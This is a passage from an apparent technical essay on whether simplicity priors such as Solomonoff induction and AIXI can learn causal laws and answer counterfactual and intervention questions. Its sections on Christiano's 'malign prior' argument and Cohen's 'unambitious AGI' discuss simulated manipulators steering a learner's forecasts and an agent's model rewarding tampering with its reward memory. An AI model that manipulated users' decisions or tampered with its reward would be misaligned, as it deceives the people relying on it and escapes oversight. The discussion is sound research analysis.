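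A law that applies the same table to every cell resembles the simple wiring, while the connections in a brain or an economy are more likely to resemble the random wiring. This comparison fits Shah's view that simplicity is a better guide to physics than to people, but it relies on what we already believe about both.

### Conditioning on an altered past

We could try to avoid looking inside the programs by changing the record and using M to forecast what comes next. As the first section mentioned, such a forecast mixes two explanations of the change. Suppose we flip cell 50 in row 1,000, the last row of the record, and forecast row 1,001. The 308-bit program no longer fits the record, but either of two short amendments would make it fit.

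| Explanation | What the program does | Extra length | Row 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state changed | Flips the cell, prints the row and continues from the altered row | About 17 bits, plus some code | Follows from the altered row |
| Only the record changed | Prints the wrong value for the cell and continues from the true row | About 17 bits, plus some code | The same as without the flip |

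Both programs need the 17 bits to specify the cell, so their weights are similar. If one program's code is 3 bits shorter on the machine we chose, it is favoured 8 to 1 for reasons unrelated to the ring.

In the ring of eight cells from the first section, flipping cell 5 of the first row changed the next row from 00110111 to 00111111, which differs only in cell 5. A forecaster that gave both explanations equal weight would be sure of the other seven cells and give cell 5 a probability of one half of being 1. But the question was what happens if the state changes, and in that case cell 5 is certainly 1.

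The next row of a real record would show which explanation was correct, but there is no next row to check when we have altered the record ourselves. We could instead flip a cell in row 500 and leave rows 501 to 1,000 unchanged, but M would then treat the flip as a misprint, because a real change would have left traces in the later rows. M would predict that the flip made no difference, which is also what the printing law implies.

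Conditioning goes wrong here because it treats the flipped cell as evidence about how the record came about. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two dice. Somebody rolls them and reports their sum and their difference. If we learn that the sum is 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference is 0. But if the person decides to report a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the chance that the difference is 0 stays at one in six.

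Confusing the two can be dangerous. In another of their examples, a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Of these resistant patients, 95 per cent have high blood pressure, and no other patients do. Doctors give a drug to 90 per cent of the patients with high blood pressure and to 10 per cent of the others. The drug saves every resistant patient who takes it and kills every other patient who takes it.

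| | Survival in the doctors' records | Survival if the choice is forced on everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 74% | 25% |
| No drug | 32% | 40% |

M would learn from these records to forecast patients' survival based on their treatment, and its forecasts would be correct as long as the doctors kept prescribing in the same way. If an official decided to treat everybody because of these forecasts, overall survival would fall from 44 to 25 per cent.

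### The same data from opposite causes

The doctors' records include blood pressure, which might give the official a hint, but in the simplest case there is no hint. Suppose X and Y are bits that each equal 1 half of the time and agree 90 per cent of the time. One hypothesis is that a fair coin decides X, and Y copies X with a 10 per cent chance of error. The other is that a fair coin decides Y, and X copies Y with the same chance of error. Under either hypothesis, both bits are 1 in 45 per cent of cases, both are 0 in 45 per cent, and they differ in the remaining 10 per cent.

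Now somebody sets X to 1. If X causes Y, Y is 1 with probability 0.9. If Y causes X, setting X has no effect on Y, so Y is still 1 with probability 0.5.

The two programs are the same except that X and Y have swapped places, so they are equally long and equally fast. (The order in which the bits appear in the record might make one of them a bit or two longer.) With equal weights, the mixture gives Y = 1 a probability of 0.7, which is wrong whichever hypothesis is true. A million more pairs would leave the answer at 0.7, because the two hypotheses are identical as probability distributions over records. They differ only in how a program arrives at the distribution, and that difference does not enter the formula for M.

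Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity is normal in structural causal models. Such a model has a function for each variable, which calculates the variable's value from other variables and from background factors, such as coin tosses, that the model leaves unexplained. To predict an intervention, we replace the function for the variable we set with a constant and leave the other functions alone. To answer a counterfactual question about a particular occasion, we do the same but keep the background factors as they were on that occasion.

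Every model therefore gives three layers of answers, about observations, interventions and counterfactuals. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced this hierarchy. A higher layer "collapses" to a lower one if every model that agrees with the true model about the lower layer also agrees with it about the higher layer. By the causal hierarchy theorem, among models with finitely many variables and no causal loops, those with any collapse form a set of measure zero. This means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have a collapse with probability 0.

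One of their examples works the same way as the 01010 exception. Two hidden coins decide what happens to a patient. The patient is treated if the coins match. The patient recovers if the first coin is heads, or if the first is tails, the second is heads and the patient is treated. The second condition is never met unless we intervene, because patients whose coins don't match aren't treated. In the records, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones recover, as if the treatment did nothing. But if we treated everybody, three quarters would recover.

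Someone who knows the result of every intervention may still be unable to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose a trial shows that half of the patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it. One possibility is that a coin toss decides each patient's recovery and the treatment has no effect. Another is that patients who get heads recover only if treated, and patients who get tails recover only if untreated. If a treated patient did not recover, the first account implies that they would not have recovered without the treatment either, while the second implies that they would have. No trial can distinguish the two accounts, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. Emadi shows that such ambiguities can add up to m bits in one family of models with 2m variables, even for someone who knows the result of every intervention.

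(There are exceptions. If X is a coin toss and Y always copies it exactly, experiments show that Y equals X every time, which leaves no room for different counterfactuals.)

The theorem doesn't show that a collapse has probability 0 under the Solomonoff prior. "Almost never" refers to smooth distributions over models, and the Solomonoff prior isn't smooth. It gives positive weight to each computable model, even though all the computable models together have measure zero under a smooth distribution.

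This hardly matters for interventions, because Bareinboim and colleagues also show that, whatever the true model is, some other model makes the same forecasts but gives different answers about interventions. For example, if the variables depend on each other, a single hidden factor could be setting all of them.

But a rival model can exist without deserving much weight. The theorem doesn't assign probabilities to models, so it is compatible with a prior that gives the true model a million times the weight of its rivals. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible. Much of their field consists of finding assumptions that, together with observations, are enough to predict the effect of an intervention. A prior that favours some causal models over others is one such assumption, though the theorem shows that observations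 cannot justify this preference. Anyone who trusts the mixture's answers to what-if questions is therefore relying on the prior weights, which the convergence theorem does not support.

### A network that forecasts orbits

Researchers have looked for a similar gap in a trained neural network, using an example from astronomy. Kepler's ellipses describe the path a planet will follow. Newton's law of gravitation predicts the same ellipses for a single planet orbiting its sun, but it also predicts how the planet would move if something knocked it off course.

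In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict planets' next positions from their earlier ones, using 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. Its forecasts for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a method that simply repeats the planet's last position.

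Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned Newton's law by training it further on examples of the force on each planet. They reasoned that a network that already represented the masses, positions and velocities should need few examples to learn the force, which is a simple function of masses and distance. They gave it 1 per cent of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

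They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems and used a computer search to find a short formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas. None resembled Newton's law, and three didn't contain the distance. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law all five times.

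The training data included the force at two moments from each test system. Since the masses don't change, this is enough to calculate the force at any other distance. The orbit alone would not be enough, because a heavy planet and a light one follow the same path around a much heavier sun. In a separate check where the two bodies had similar masses, the formula was still wrong.

The same paper suggests that such a network might instead learn just enough to predict the next step. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on records of the board game Othello, and these nearly always predicted legal moves. When they further trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same set of next moves as the right one.

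Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure came largely from the network's design. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring positions, and it learned this only roughly. The researchers gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

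The length of the history available to the network then made a large difference. Liu and colleagues tested which quantities they could compute from the network's internal activity with a linear formula.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network represented the force almost perfectly with two positions, but with a hundred it represented the ellipse instead. It also forecast better with a hundred, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the smallest forecasting error would therefore have meant choosing the one that represented the force less accurately.

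The orbits in this reply were simpler than in the original experiment, with one planet, one time interval and the same sun throughout. Being able to read the force off the network also doesn't prove that the network uses it. A more direct test would be to knock a planet off course and compare the forecasts with its new path. A network that fits an ellipse to the last hundred positions should forecast badly at first, because most of those positions belong to the old orbit. A network that needs only two positions should forecast well again as soon as it has two from the new orbit.

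Neither experiment tests the priors. A trained network doesn't weight programs by their length, so its failure to find Newton's law doesn't show that the Solomonoff prior would fail. But a learner using one of these priors would face a similar choice with these data. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other and calculated the paths from Kepler's equation, so a program that uses only ellipses would fit the entire record. It isn't obvious whether that program or one with Newton's law is shorter. The ellipse program is probably faster, because it can calculate each position directly instead of following the planet in many small steps. If it were a thousand times faster, its advantage under S_Kt would be about 10 bits.

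Observing more orbits of the same kind would not change the odds between the two programs. In the real solar system, however, the planets pull each other slightly off their ellipses. A long enough record of these deviations would count heavily against the ellipse program, without any need to intervene on the planets.

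## From a stream of observations to a model of the world

So far the learner has received the whole history, all 100 cells of every row. People learning physics observe only part of the world. The engineer with the valve, for example, sees a pressure gauge and whatever else is in front of her, and has to infer the rest of the plant. If we give M one observer's data as a string, it keeps every program whose output matches that string, whether or not the program contains anything like a plant.

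Many of these programs have two parts. One simulates a world, and the other, the read-out rule, finds the observer's data in that world and prints them. The law and initial condition specify only the simulation, so the read-out rule adds to the program's length.

### What it costs to find the observer

Suppose a ring of a million cells follows Rule 110, and its first row is the first million binary digits of π, which perhaps 100 bits of code can produce. Somewhere in the first million rows, an observer starts watching a single cell and carries on for 10,000 rows. Here are three programs that print her record:

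| Program | World | Read-out | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the record | none | none | up to 10,000 bits |
| Start from her surroundings | 208 bits of law, 19,999 cells | 20 bits of code | about 20,200 bits |
| Simulate the whole ring | 208 bits of law, 100 bits for π | 20 bits for the cell, 20 for the row, 20 of code | 368 bits |

The last value she sees depends on 19,999 cells of the row in which she began, so writing out her surroundings takes twice as many bits as her record has. The whole ring is fifty times larger than those surroundings, but its program is far shorter, because the law and π generate the surroundings and 40 bits are enough to find her in them. (Pooling the weights of all the surroundings that give the same record helps the second program, but it still loses to the third unless the record is very repetitive.)

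In the original toy world, with its random first row, a program needs no bits to specify the observer's position, because it can count cells from the one she watches and begin with the row in which she starts watching. This program's law is Rule 110, but its first row isn't the world's first row, and it contains nothing about what happened earlier.

We can do the same calculation for a person, who receives about 10^16 bits of sense data over 80 years at ten million bits per second. The Earth contains about 10^51 electrons, so at one bit per electron, a description of its state is about 10^35 times as long as the data it has to explain. One bit per electron is a crude estimate, and M again pools programs that differ only in details the person never notices, but it still takes bits to specify the details that affect her data.

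A simulation of the whole universe avoids most of this if the Earth follows from simple laws and a simple starting state. The laws and starting state might take a few hundred bits, though nobody has written such a program. The observable universe holds about 10^185 Planck volumes (cubes whose sides are the Planck length, a tiny unit of distance), so specifying one takes about 615 bits, and specifying a moment since the Big Bang takes about 200 more. The rule for recognising a human and reading her senses could be much longer. If it needs as much information as the working part of human DNA, that's perhaps 10^8 bits, still a tiny fraction of 10^16.

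Manin's picture of science, in which initial conditions can be indefinitely complex, would undermine this calculation if it applied to the universe as a whole. Quantum chance also makes the program longer, since it has to specify every random outcome that appears in the data, but a program that just stores the data has to include those outcomes too. If the universe's initial conditions were simple, the shortest straightforward program contains a law for the whole universe, which is a better basis for what-if questions than a list of one person's experiences.

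### Worlds without inputs or outputs

The law still doesn't determine where the observer is. In the ring of eight cells from the first section, suppose an observer has recorded 0, 0, 1. Both cell 2 and cell 5 fit:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2, as it happened | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cell 5, as it happened | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cell 2, with cell 5 of row 1 flipped | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cell 5, with cell 5 of row 1 flipped | 1 | 1 | 0 |

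The two programs have the same law and the same history, but they differ on every bit this observer would have seen after the flip. A fourth row distinguishes them, because cell 2 then holds 1 and cell 5 holds 0. More data don't always help, though. One program might read the engineer's data at the pressure sensor and another at the far end of the cable. They make the same predictions as long as the cable works, but different ones about what she would see if somebody cut it.

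The same freedom exists on the input side, in how an action enters the model. Cohen and Hutter (2025) discuss it in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which rebuts arguments that AI systems trained to imitate people would cause human extinction. They point out that the real world has no inputs or outputs, but a world-model needs them, because anyone using it to choose an action must be able to put in each option and get an assessment out. The rules by which the model's state evolves don't determine how an action changes that state, or which part of the state counts as an observation. A perfect record of the planet wouldn't determine how actions enter the model either, since it would include only the actions people took.

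Cohen and Hutter consider this gap unavoidable and harmless, and note that many successful world-models have inputs and outputs. They also mention that explicit inputs can be avoided by having the model produce actions and observations together and then conditioning on an action. This has the same problem as the doctors' records in the last section, where conditioning on a treatment gave the wrong answer about the effect of imposing it.

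Cohen and Hutter use an example to show how simplicity can favor one model over another when both fit the same observations. A subroutine inside a predictor decides which calculations to run next. In one model of its situation, its choices affect only the computation until that computation is finished. In the other, they change the state of a computer on Earth, which might affect its surroundings through side channels such as hardware faults. Both models fit everything that has happened, because engineers build computers so that such effects don't normally occur. Cohen and Hutter argue that the first model is much simpler, because the second has to connect the subroutine's choices to a particular machine in a model of the planet.

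They find this reassuring, since a subroutine with the narrow model has no reason to try to influence the outside world. It is less reassuring for learning dynamics, because the computer is on Earth and the simplest model that fits the record leaves out what an untried action could do there.

### Programs with reasoners in them

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the cost of the read-out rule favours a very odd kind of program. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* fleshes out his argument with examples. "Malign" here means that programs of this kind have enough weight to let somebody manipulate the forecasts. The argument goes roughly like this:

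1. A short program simulates a large, simple universe for a very long time. Intelligent life evolves there and spreads.
2. Some of the inhabitants realise that people in other universes may use M to make decisions. Whoever controls the output of a short program can influence those people, and the program that computes the inhabitants' own universe is short.
3. They look for places in their universe that a simple read-out rule would pick out. By simulating other universes, they work out what data a user of M would have seen, and they write those data in such places.
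4. The data match the user's record up to an important decision. After that, the inhabitants write whatever continuation would push the decision their way.

Such a program and the straightforward one must both specify a universe, but such a program may need fewer bits for the read-out. An ordinary camera on Earth is nowhere special, so a rule that finds it must distinguish it from every other place. The inhabitants can choose a conspicuous place to write in, and they would copy only data that somebody uses to make important decisions. Suppose it takes 800 bits to pick out a camera from all the places in our universe, but only 100 to pick out one important user of M from all such users. The inhabitants' program then has 700 bits left for everything else in the scheme.

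*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes a variant by Wei Dai in which the manipulators live under the same laws as their targets. The program for the real planet has the length

K(laws) + K(initial condition, given the laws) + length of a pointer to the planet,

and the program for a simulated copy has the length

K(laws) + K(the manipulators' initial condition, given the laws) + length of a pointer to the copy.

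If the manipulators build a trillion physical copies of the planet, the pointer to each copy may be about as long as the pointer to the original. Together, the copies then have about a trillion times the original's weight, an advantage of about 40 bits. This assumes that civilisations able to build such copies would do so fairly often.

### Whether the reasoners save any bits

Cohen and Hutter reply that the manipulators have to find the camera too. Their chance of picking our planet and the right camera is low for the same reason that the straightforward read-out rule is long. They can improve their chances by considering only worlds that are important and open to manipulation, but then a program could draw from that same set of worlds directly, without simulating anybody. Cohen and Hutter think this would be simpler than describing beings who carry out a plan that takes a lot of resources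 and can never check whether it worked. They add that if the version with manipulators were simpler, we ought to believe it about our own lives.

Cohen had argued with Christiano before, largely about step 3. The inhabitants can study their laws of physics, but they can't see which places the machine reads because the output doesn't affect their world, so Cohen concluded that they could only guess. Christiano answered that nobody built the camera on Earth with a read-out rule in mind, whereas the inhabitants can write the same data in many conspicuous places, for instance by controlling the most energetic events in their universe.

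Cohen roughly guessed that the whole scheme would take about 96 bits, and that a program that picks out important data directly would take 30. A gap of 66 bits is a factor of nearly 10^20, but Christiano thought it extremely likely that the scheme was shorter. Nobody has calculated either length, and I don't see how anyone could at present.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a partial change of mind, prompted by conversations with Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy, Scott Garrabrant and especially Sam Eisenstat. The earlier view was that M simply reasons well, so if M gives weight to being in a simulation, we should too, and no manipulation is involved. But M doesn't include the assumption that the predictor is inside the world. Under M, the data could just as well come from the interior of a star or a cloud of dust, so a program needs extra bits to specify that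 the data are read from a robot's sensors. We know that whatever reasons about our universe is part of it, so we wouldn't penalize a program for those bits. The manipulators' program doesn't need extra bits for most of this information, because the manipulators care only about decision-makers.

The change of mind was limited because the argument depends on several conditions. The other universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may be long. Its inhabitants need enormous computing power and a strong wish to influence universes they'll never see. Their targets must be able to work out what these manipulators want. The essay's guess is still that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", but it no longer identifies an obvious flaw in the logic.

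Kosoy thinks the problem isn't specific to Solomonoff's formula and threatens any learner that prefers simple explanations, is capable enough to work out which civilisations simple universes tend to produce, and uses hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations. She calls the last feature "Cartesian", after Descartes, who started from his own experience and tried to infer a world. Such a learner has to explain why it has these observations and not somebody else's, and a good explanation is that manipulators singled it out. If she's right, a better measure of simplicity won't help. The hypotheses would have to describe a world that includes the learner, instead of a data stream and a world that produces it.

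The regret bound gives some protection. Suppose manipulators' programs have a thousand times the weight of the true program, and the true program is deterministic. From then on, M can lose at most about 10 bits more than the true program, so it can give the actual next bit a probability of one half or less fewer than ten times. Every manipulator who writes a false continuation is refuted by the next observation. But these errors can come at any time, and one at the right moment is all the manipulators want. (If M's forecasts influence what happens next, even this bound needs further conditions.)

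### Right forecasts from a different world

Whether the manipulators ever write a false continuation matters little for learning dynamics. Even if they never do, and their program forecasts the engineer's gauge perfectly forever, the law in that program is the physics of another universe. The valve exists in it, if at all, as part of a calculation that someone in that universe is running.

This can happen without manipulators. Since Rule 110 can carry out any computation, a large ring with a suitable first row could compute the rows of a small ring that follows another table, such as Rule 30. An observer who sees only the small ring's cells, decoded by the read-out rule, lives in a world that follows Rule 30, although the law in the program is Rule 110. "What if this cell had been different?" has a definite answer for either ring, but it is a different question for each. Flipping one cell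 of the small ring would mean changing a whole pattern of cells in the large one, and flipping one cell of the large ring might wreck the computation.

So even if we solved the difficulties in the last two sections and could divide every program correctly into law and state, we might pick out the wrong law. To get the engineer's answer, we would have to find and change the valve inside the simulated calculation without changing the surrounding universe. If the other universe's inhabitants had found a shortcut that produced the gauge readings without simulating a plant, there would be no valve to change.

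### What a charge for time changes

A speed prior may not rule out a program that predicts a gauge by simulating a world containing a computer that simulates another world. Under S_Kt, taking 10^30 times as many steps as simulating our universe directly adds only 100 bits to the program's penalty. In Christiano's argument, the program could need over 100 fewer bits for the read-out.

A speed prior's penalty for computation also applies to the straightforward program, which computes a whole universe to predict one instrument, and an ordinary computer may be unable to do the quantum part of that computation. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* points out that cut-offs on running time will usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis. The search would then succeed by finding some efficient program that predicts well, perhaps one that is itself a method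 of induction. The parts of that program needn't match anything in a scientific theory. Another commenter doesn't see this as a problem, because working scientists also use approximations and the error bounds still hold. The first replies that the bounds don't prevent such a program from being wrong about actions that nobody is likely to choose.

Both have a point. A fast program for the plant might represent pressures and flow rates instead of atoms, and we could use it to answer questions about the valve very well. But a fast program could also be a compact summary of past gauge readings, like the ellipses that fitted the planets' orbits. A time penalty favours whichever program runs faster, and that isn't always the one that represents the valve.

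In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Michael Cohen proposed a heavier, adjustable penalty on computation time to rule out one wrong model. His learner answers questions in a closed room, and a human operator rewards it. The reward is what the operator enters in the intended model, but whatever the computer's memory holds in the wrong one, so tampering with the memory from outside could increase the reward. The two models make the same predictions as long as nobody tampers with the memory. Cohen reasoned that the wrong model would run more slowly because it has to simulate more of the outside world.

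Christiano objected that simulated beings could turn simple models of the world into fast approximations, which would reduce the penalty. Cohen thought that a general-purpose reasoner would always run a given method more slowly than a program built for it. That seems right, but it also matters how much slower the reasoner is and how large the penalty is. Cohen later replaced the prior, and the version published in 2020 relies on an assumption about how much memory the models need.

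Data alone can't do this job, because they test a model only along the path the learner actually takes. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, one commenter thought this harmless if two models agree about everything that happens, unless the wrong model predicts low rewards for actions the learner has never tried and so keeps it from trying them. The learner will discover the mistake only if it sometimes explores and the models disagree about what exploring would reveal.

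## Learning from actions and experiments

An engineer who wonders what closing a valve would do can close it and watch the gauge. One participant in the 2019 debate argued similarly that physicists don't rely on Occam's razor alone, because they can carry out a what-if question as an experiment and use the result to work out which facts belong to the laws and which to the initial conditions. Another objected that an experiment shows only what happens in the one timeline we have. The first answered that the outcome was hypothetical before anybody ran the experiment, and the second replied that this is true of anything that hasn't happened yet.

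The first participant was talking about interventions and the second about counterfactuals. If somebody flips cell 50 of row 1,001 in the toy world, row 1,002 shows the result of that intervention. But no experiment can show what would have followed a flip in row 500. The nearest substitute is to rebuild row 500 in the ring with the cell flipped and let the ring run for another 500 rows. This gives the right answer if the law hasn't changed in the meantime, but it requires setting every cell that matters. The first participant conceded that nobody could do this if the outcome depended on the complete state of the universe.

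Still, a few experiments can distinguish hypotheses that a million passive observations cannot. For example, the two bits X and Y agree 90 per cent of the time, and either could cause the other. Each time we set X to 1 and observe Y, the result favours the true hypothesis by at least half a bit on average, so 20 experiments typically give odds of about a thousand to one or better. To test whether the law has the 01010 exception, we only need to flip the middle cell of one 01110 and observe what follows.

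### Actions as inputs to the programs

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that he introduced in 2000, extends the Solomonoff prior to a learner that acts. At each step the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, giving later rewards less weight. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe the mixture it uses. Each hypothesis is a program that reads the actions and prints the observations, rewards included:

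ξ(observations ‖ actions) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that print these observations when given these actions.

A program can't use an action before the agent has taken it. The mixture predicts the observations and takes the actions as given, and the double bar separates the two. As Cohen and Hutter pointed out, the world doesn't determine how an action enters a model, so each program still has its own rule. But now the results of the actions are evidence for or against that rule.

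This format helps with the degenerate decompositions. Suppose an experimenter flips one cell of the ring after every tenth row. The program with Rule 110 reads her choice as an input and needs only a little extra code to apply it. The printing law ignores its input, so it has to store which cell she flipped each time, or its later rows will be wrong. If she picks the cells at random, each flip adds about 6.6 bits, the cost of specifying one cell in a hundred. After a hundred flips the printing law is some 660 bits longer than the true law, instead of 10. (If she works through the cells in order, the printing law can contain that rule, and the gap stops growing.)

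Other bad laws are consistent with every experiment that flips one cell at a time. Under one such law, single flips might work exactly as in Rule 110, while flipping two cells at once has no effect. Specifying this exception takes perhaps 15 extra bits.

The convergence results have the same limitation. For any sequence of actions, dominance again keeps the mixture's total log loss within a fixed number of bits of the true environment's. Leike and Hutter also cite a theorem from Hutter's 2005 book showing that, while AIXI follows its own policy (its rule for choosing actions), its estimate of the reward that policy will bring converges to the true value with probability 1. Its estimates for actions it doesn't take generally need not converge.

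### Dogmatic priors

An agent that tried everything would close this gap, but AIXI tries an action only if its prior makes the action look worthwhile. Leike and Hutter prove that a legitimate universal prior can indefinitely keep AIXI from trying an action.

Suppose an agent runs the engineer's plant, and its reward is the plant's output. Start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and construct an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the valve stays open. If the agent ever closes the valve, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. Now mix the two:

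ξ′ = ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ, for a small number ε such as 0.01.

The new mixture still gives every computable environment a positive weight, so it is universal. While the valve stays open, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so ν's share of the weight stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99 per cent. The agent therefore expects at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099 from closing the valve. It leaves the valve open as long as the reward ξ predicts for doing so is more than 0.01. Even if an open valve yields 0.3 and a closed one would yield 0.9, the agent never closes the valve and so never learns this.

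Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, and they can construct one for any computable policy. The change has little effect on prediction. Since ξ′ gives every record at least 1/200 of the probability ξ does, the bound on log loss rises by less than 8 bits. On records with the valve open, the actual loss rises by about 1 bit.

The same construction can make AIXI fail at a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit. If the dogmatic prior is built around a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI follows that policy and does worse than random guessing. An agent that maximizes only the next reward predicts well in the same task, because the prospect of losing later rewards doesn't affect its choices.

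They also describe an "indifference prior" for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. Its machine uses m extra random bits to scramble the agent's actions before running the program. Under the resulting mixture, the predicted observations are the same whatever the agent does, for all m steps. The mixture therefore implies that changing an action would make no difference, as the printing law does. This machine has no program of m bits or fewer, so when m is large it's easy to dismiss as contrived.

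The dogmatic machine is harder to dismiss. Leike and Hutter call it unnatural too, but it passes the obvious test, which is to require that a machine and a reference machine can each imitate the other with a short interpreter. With ε = 0.01, one interpreter takes about 7 bits. The other mainly has to describe the policy, and "leave the valve open" is a short description. In any case, we would still have to choose the reference machine.

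The argument holds however we measure simplicity. Leike and Hutter say that it applies to any Bayesian mixture over environments that respond to actions, if we are free to reweight the mixture. A penalty on running time therefore gives no general protection.

One repair is to add periods of forced exploration to a Bayesian agent, as Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) does. The agent would then eventually test the valve. The gap between its expected reward and the best achievable one, averaged over time, shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal machine is used. No agent can guarantee that the gap itself shrinks to zero in all of these environments.

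Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions even when it knows they are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard after doing permanent damage. Once it has wrecked the plant beyond repair, doing nothing may be the best remaining policy, and an agent that does nothing then has a gap of zero. Exploration also teaches an agent only about actions it can take, so it doesn't help with a law that fails at energies no laboratory can reach.

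### Actions and observations in one record

We could instead keep the original prior M and write the valve settings and gauge readings into one string, with each setting followed by its reading. Solomonoff's theorem then no longer applies directly, because it requires the whole string to come from a computable distribution, and we have no reason to think that the engineer's choices do.

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) studies the simplest case, in which someone chooses each odd bit freely and each even bit repeats the one before it. A child would soon learn to predict the even bits, but it had been an open question for six years whether M does.

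The answer depends on the programs that print the record and then stop printing, which usually don't matter. The normalised predictor excludes them by dividing by M(x0) + M(x1) instead of M(x). Lattimore and colleagues prove that if a computable rule sometimes predicts the next bit and is always right when it does, the normalised predictor's probability for those bits tends to 1, however irregular the other bits are. The unnormalised M can fail even when each even bit repeats the bit before it. For some such sequences, its probability for the correct even bit repeatedly drops below 1 by a fixed amount, because the programs that stop printing hold the remaining probability.

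That theorem gave no rate of convergence, and its proof used a result that the paper cites only as a private communication. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) report that they couldn't find a public version of the result. Their preprint gives bounds that don't rely on it. The "error" here is the probability the predictor assigns to the wrong bit, and k is the length in bits of a program for the pattern.

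| How the inputs enter | What a program must compute | Total | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same string, normalised M | Any computable pattern | Squared errors | of order k⁴ × 4^k |
| In the same string, normalised M | A label for each input, within a fixed time limit | Squared errors | of order k³ × (log k)⁴ |
| In the same string, normalised M | The label 0 for every input | Errors | none that holds for all inputs |
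| Separately, as in AIXI | A label for each input | Errors | k × ln 2, plus a constant |

For a 208-bit rule, the first bound has more than a hundred digits, the second is about 3 × 10^10, ignoring constants, and the last is about 144 plus the constant. In the third row, the total error can grow roughly logarithmically with the number of inputs. This rules out the bound Lattimore and colleagues had hoped for, which was a multiple of the rule's complexity.

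Mixing inputs into the string harms prediction so much because programs can then gain weight by predicting the inputs. For example, a program might store the whole record so far, including the valve settings, and then print a wrong gauge reading. Its rule for the gauge is wrong, but it reproduces every setting correctly, which offsets part of the penalty for its length. There are always more programs like it, and someone who chooses the settings to suit them can make the small errors add up without limit. When the settings arrive as separate inputs, programs gain no weight from them.

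These theorems cover only the inputs that occur. If the engineer closes the valve ten times and never again, a limit over infinitely many readings doesn't guarantee that the forecast for an eleventh closing would be accurate. The theorems also assume that the record so far, including the latest input, fully determines the reading. When a hidden factor influences both the choice of input and the reading, a learner relying on the record can make wrong forecasts as soon as it starts choosing the inputs itself.

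### Treating one's own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A forecaster trained on records of the expert, without being told where the prize was, learns to predict that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize, and this prediction is always correct.

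Now the forecaster has to choose a box. It gives each one a probability of one half of holding the prize and happens to pick box 1. If it adds this choice to the record and forecasts as before, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have been just as certain that the prize was there.

The mistake is in the use of Bayes' rule. When the expert chooses, the probability of choosing box 1 is 1 if the prize is there and 0 if it isn't, so

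probability that the prize is in box 1 = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

When the forecaster tosses a coin, the probability of choosing box 1 is one half wherever the prize is:

probability that the prize is in box 1 = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

Ortega and colleagues therefore treat the forecaster's own action as an intervention, which changes what happens next but carries no information about what came before. The outcome of the action is still evidence, since finding the frog in box 1 means the prize must be in box 2. A model that learns from the effects of its actions, but not from the actions themselves, will converge to the expert's behaviour under broad conditions.

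If M were given only the expert's records, it would make the same mistake, and more records would only make it more confident. Correcting the mistake requires information that the records don't contain. For example, if a host secretly put the prize into whichever box somebody opened, the expert's records would look the same, but choosing box 1 really would put the prize there. Ortega and colleagues stress that working out the effect of an intervention requires knowing the causal structure. AIXI doesn't have to correct for its own choices, because it assigns no probabilities to its actions and uses them only to select which predictions apply.

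The problem also disappears if the forecaster can see what the expert saw. Once it knows where the prize is, the expert's choice of box gives it no further information. In practice, rich observations may include most of what the expert saw.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

In AIXI, the agent is outside the world it predicts, but a real agent is part of that world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead uses hypotheses, called "universes", that include the agent. The agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, so its actions become evidence about the rest of the universe.

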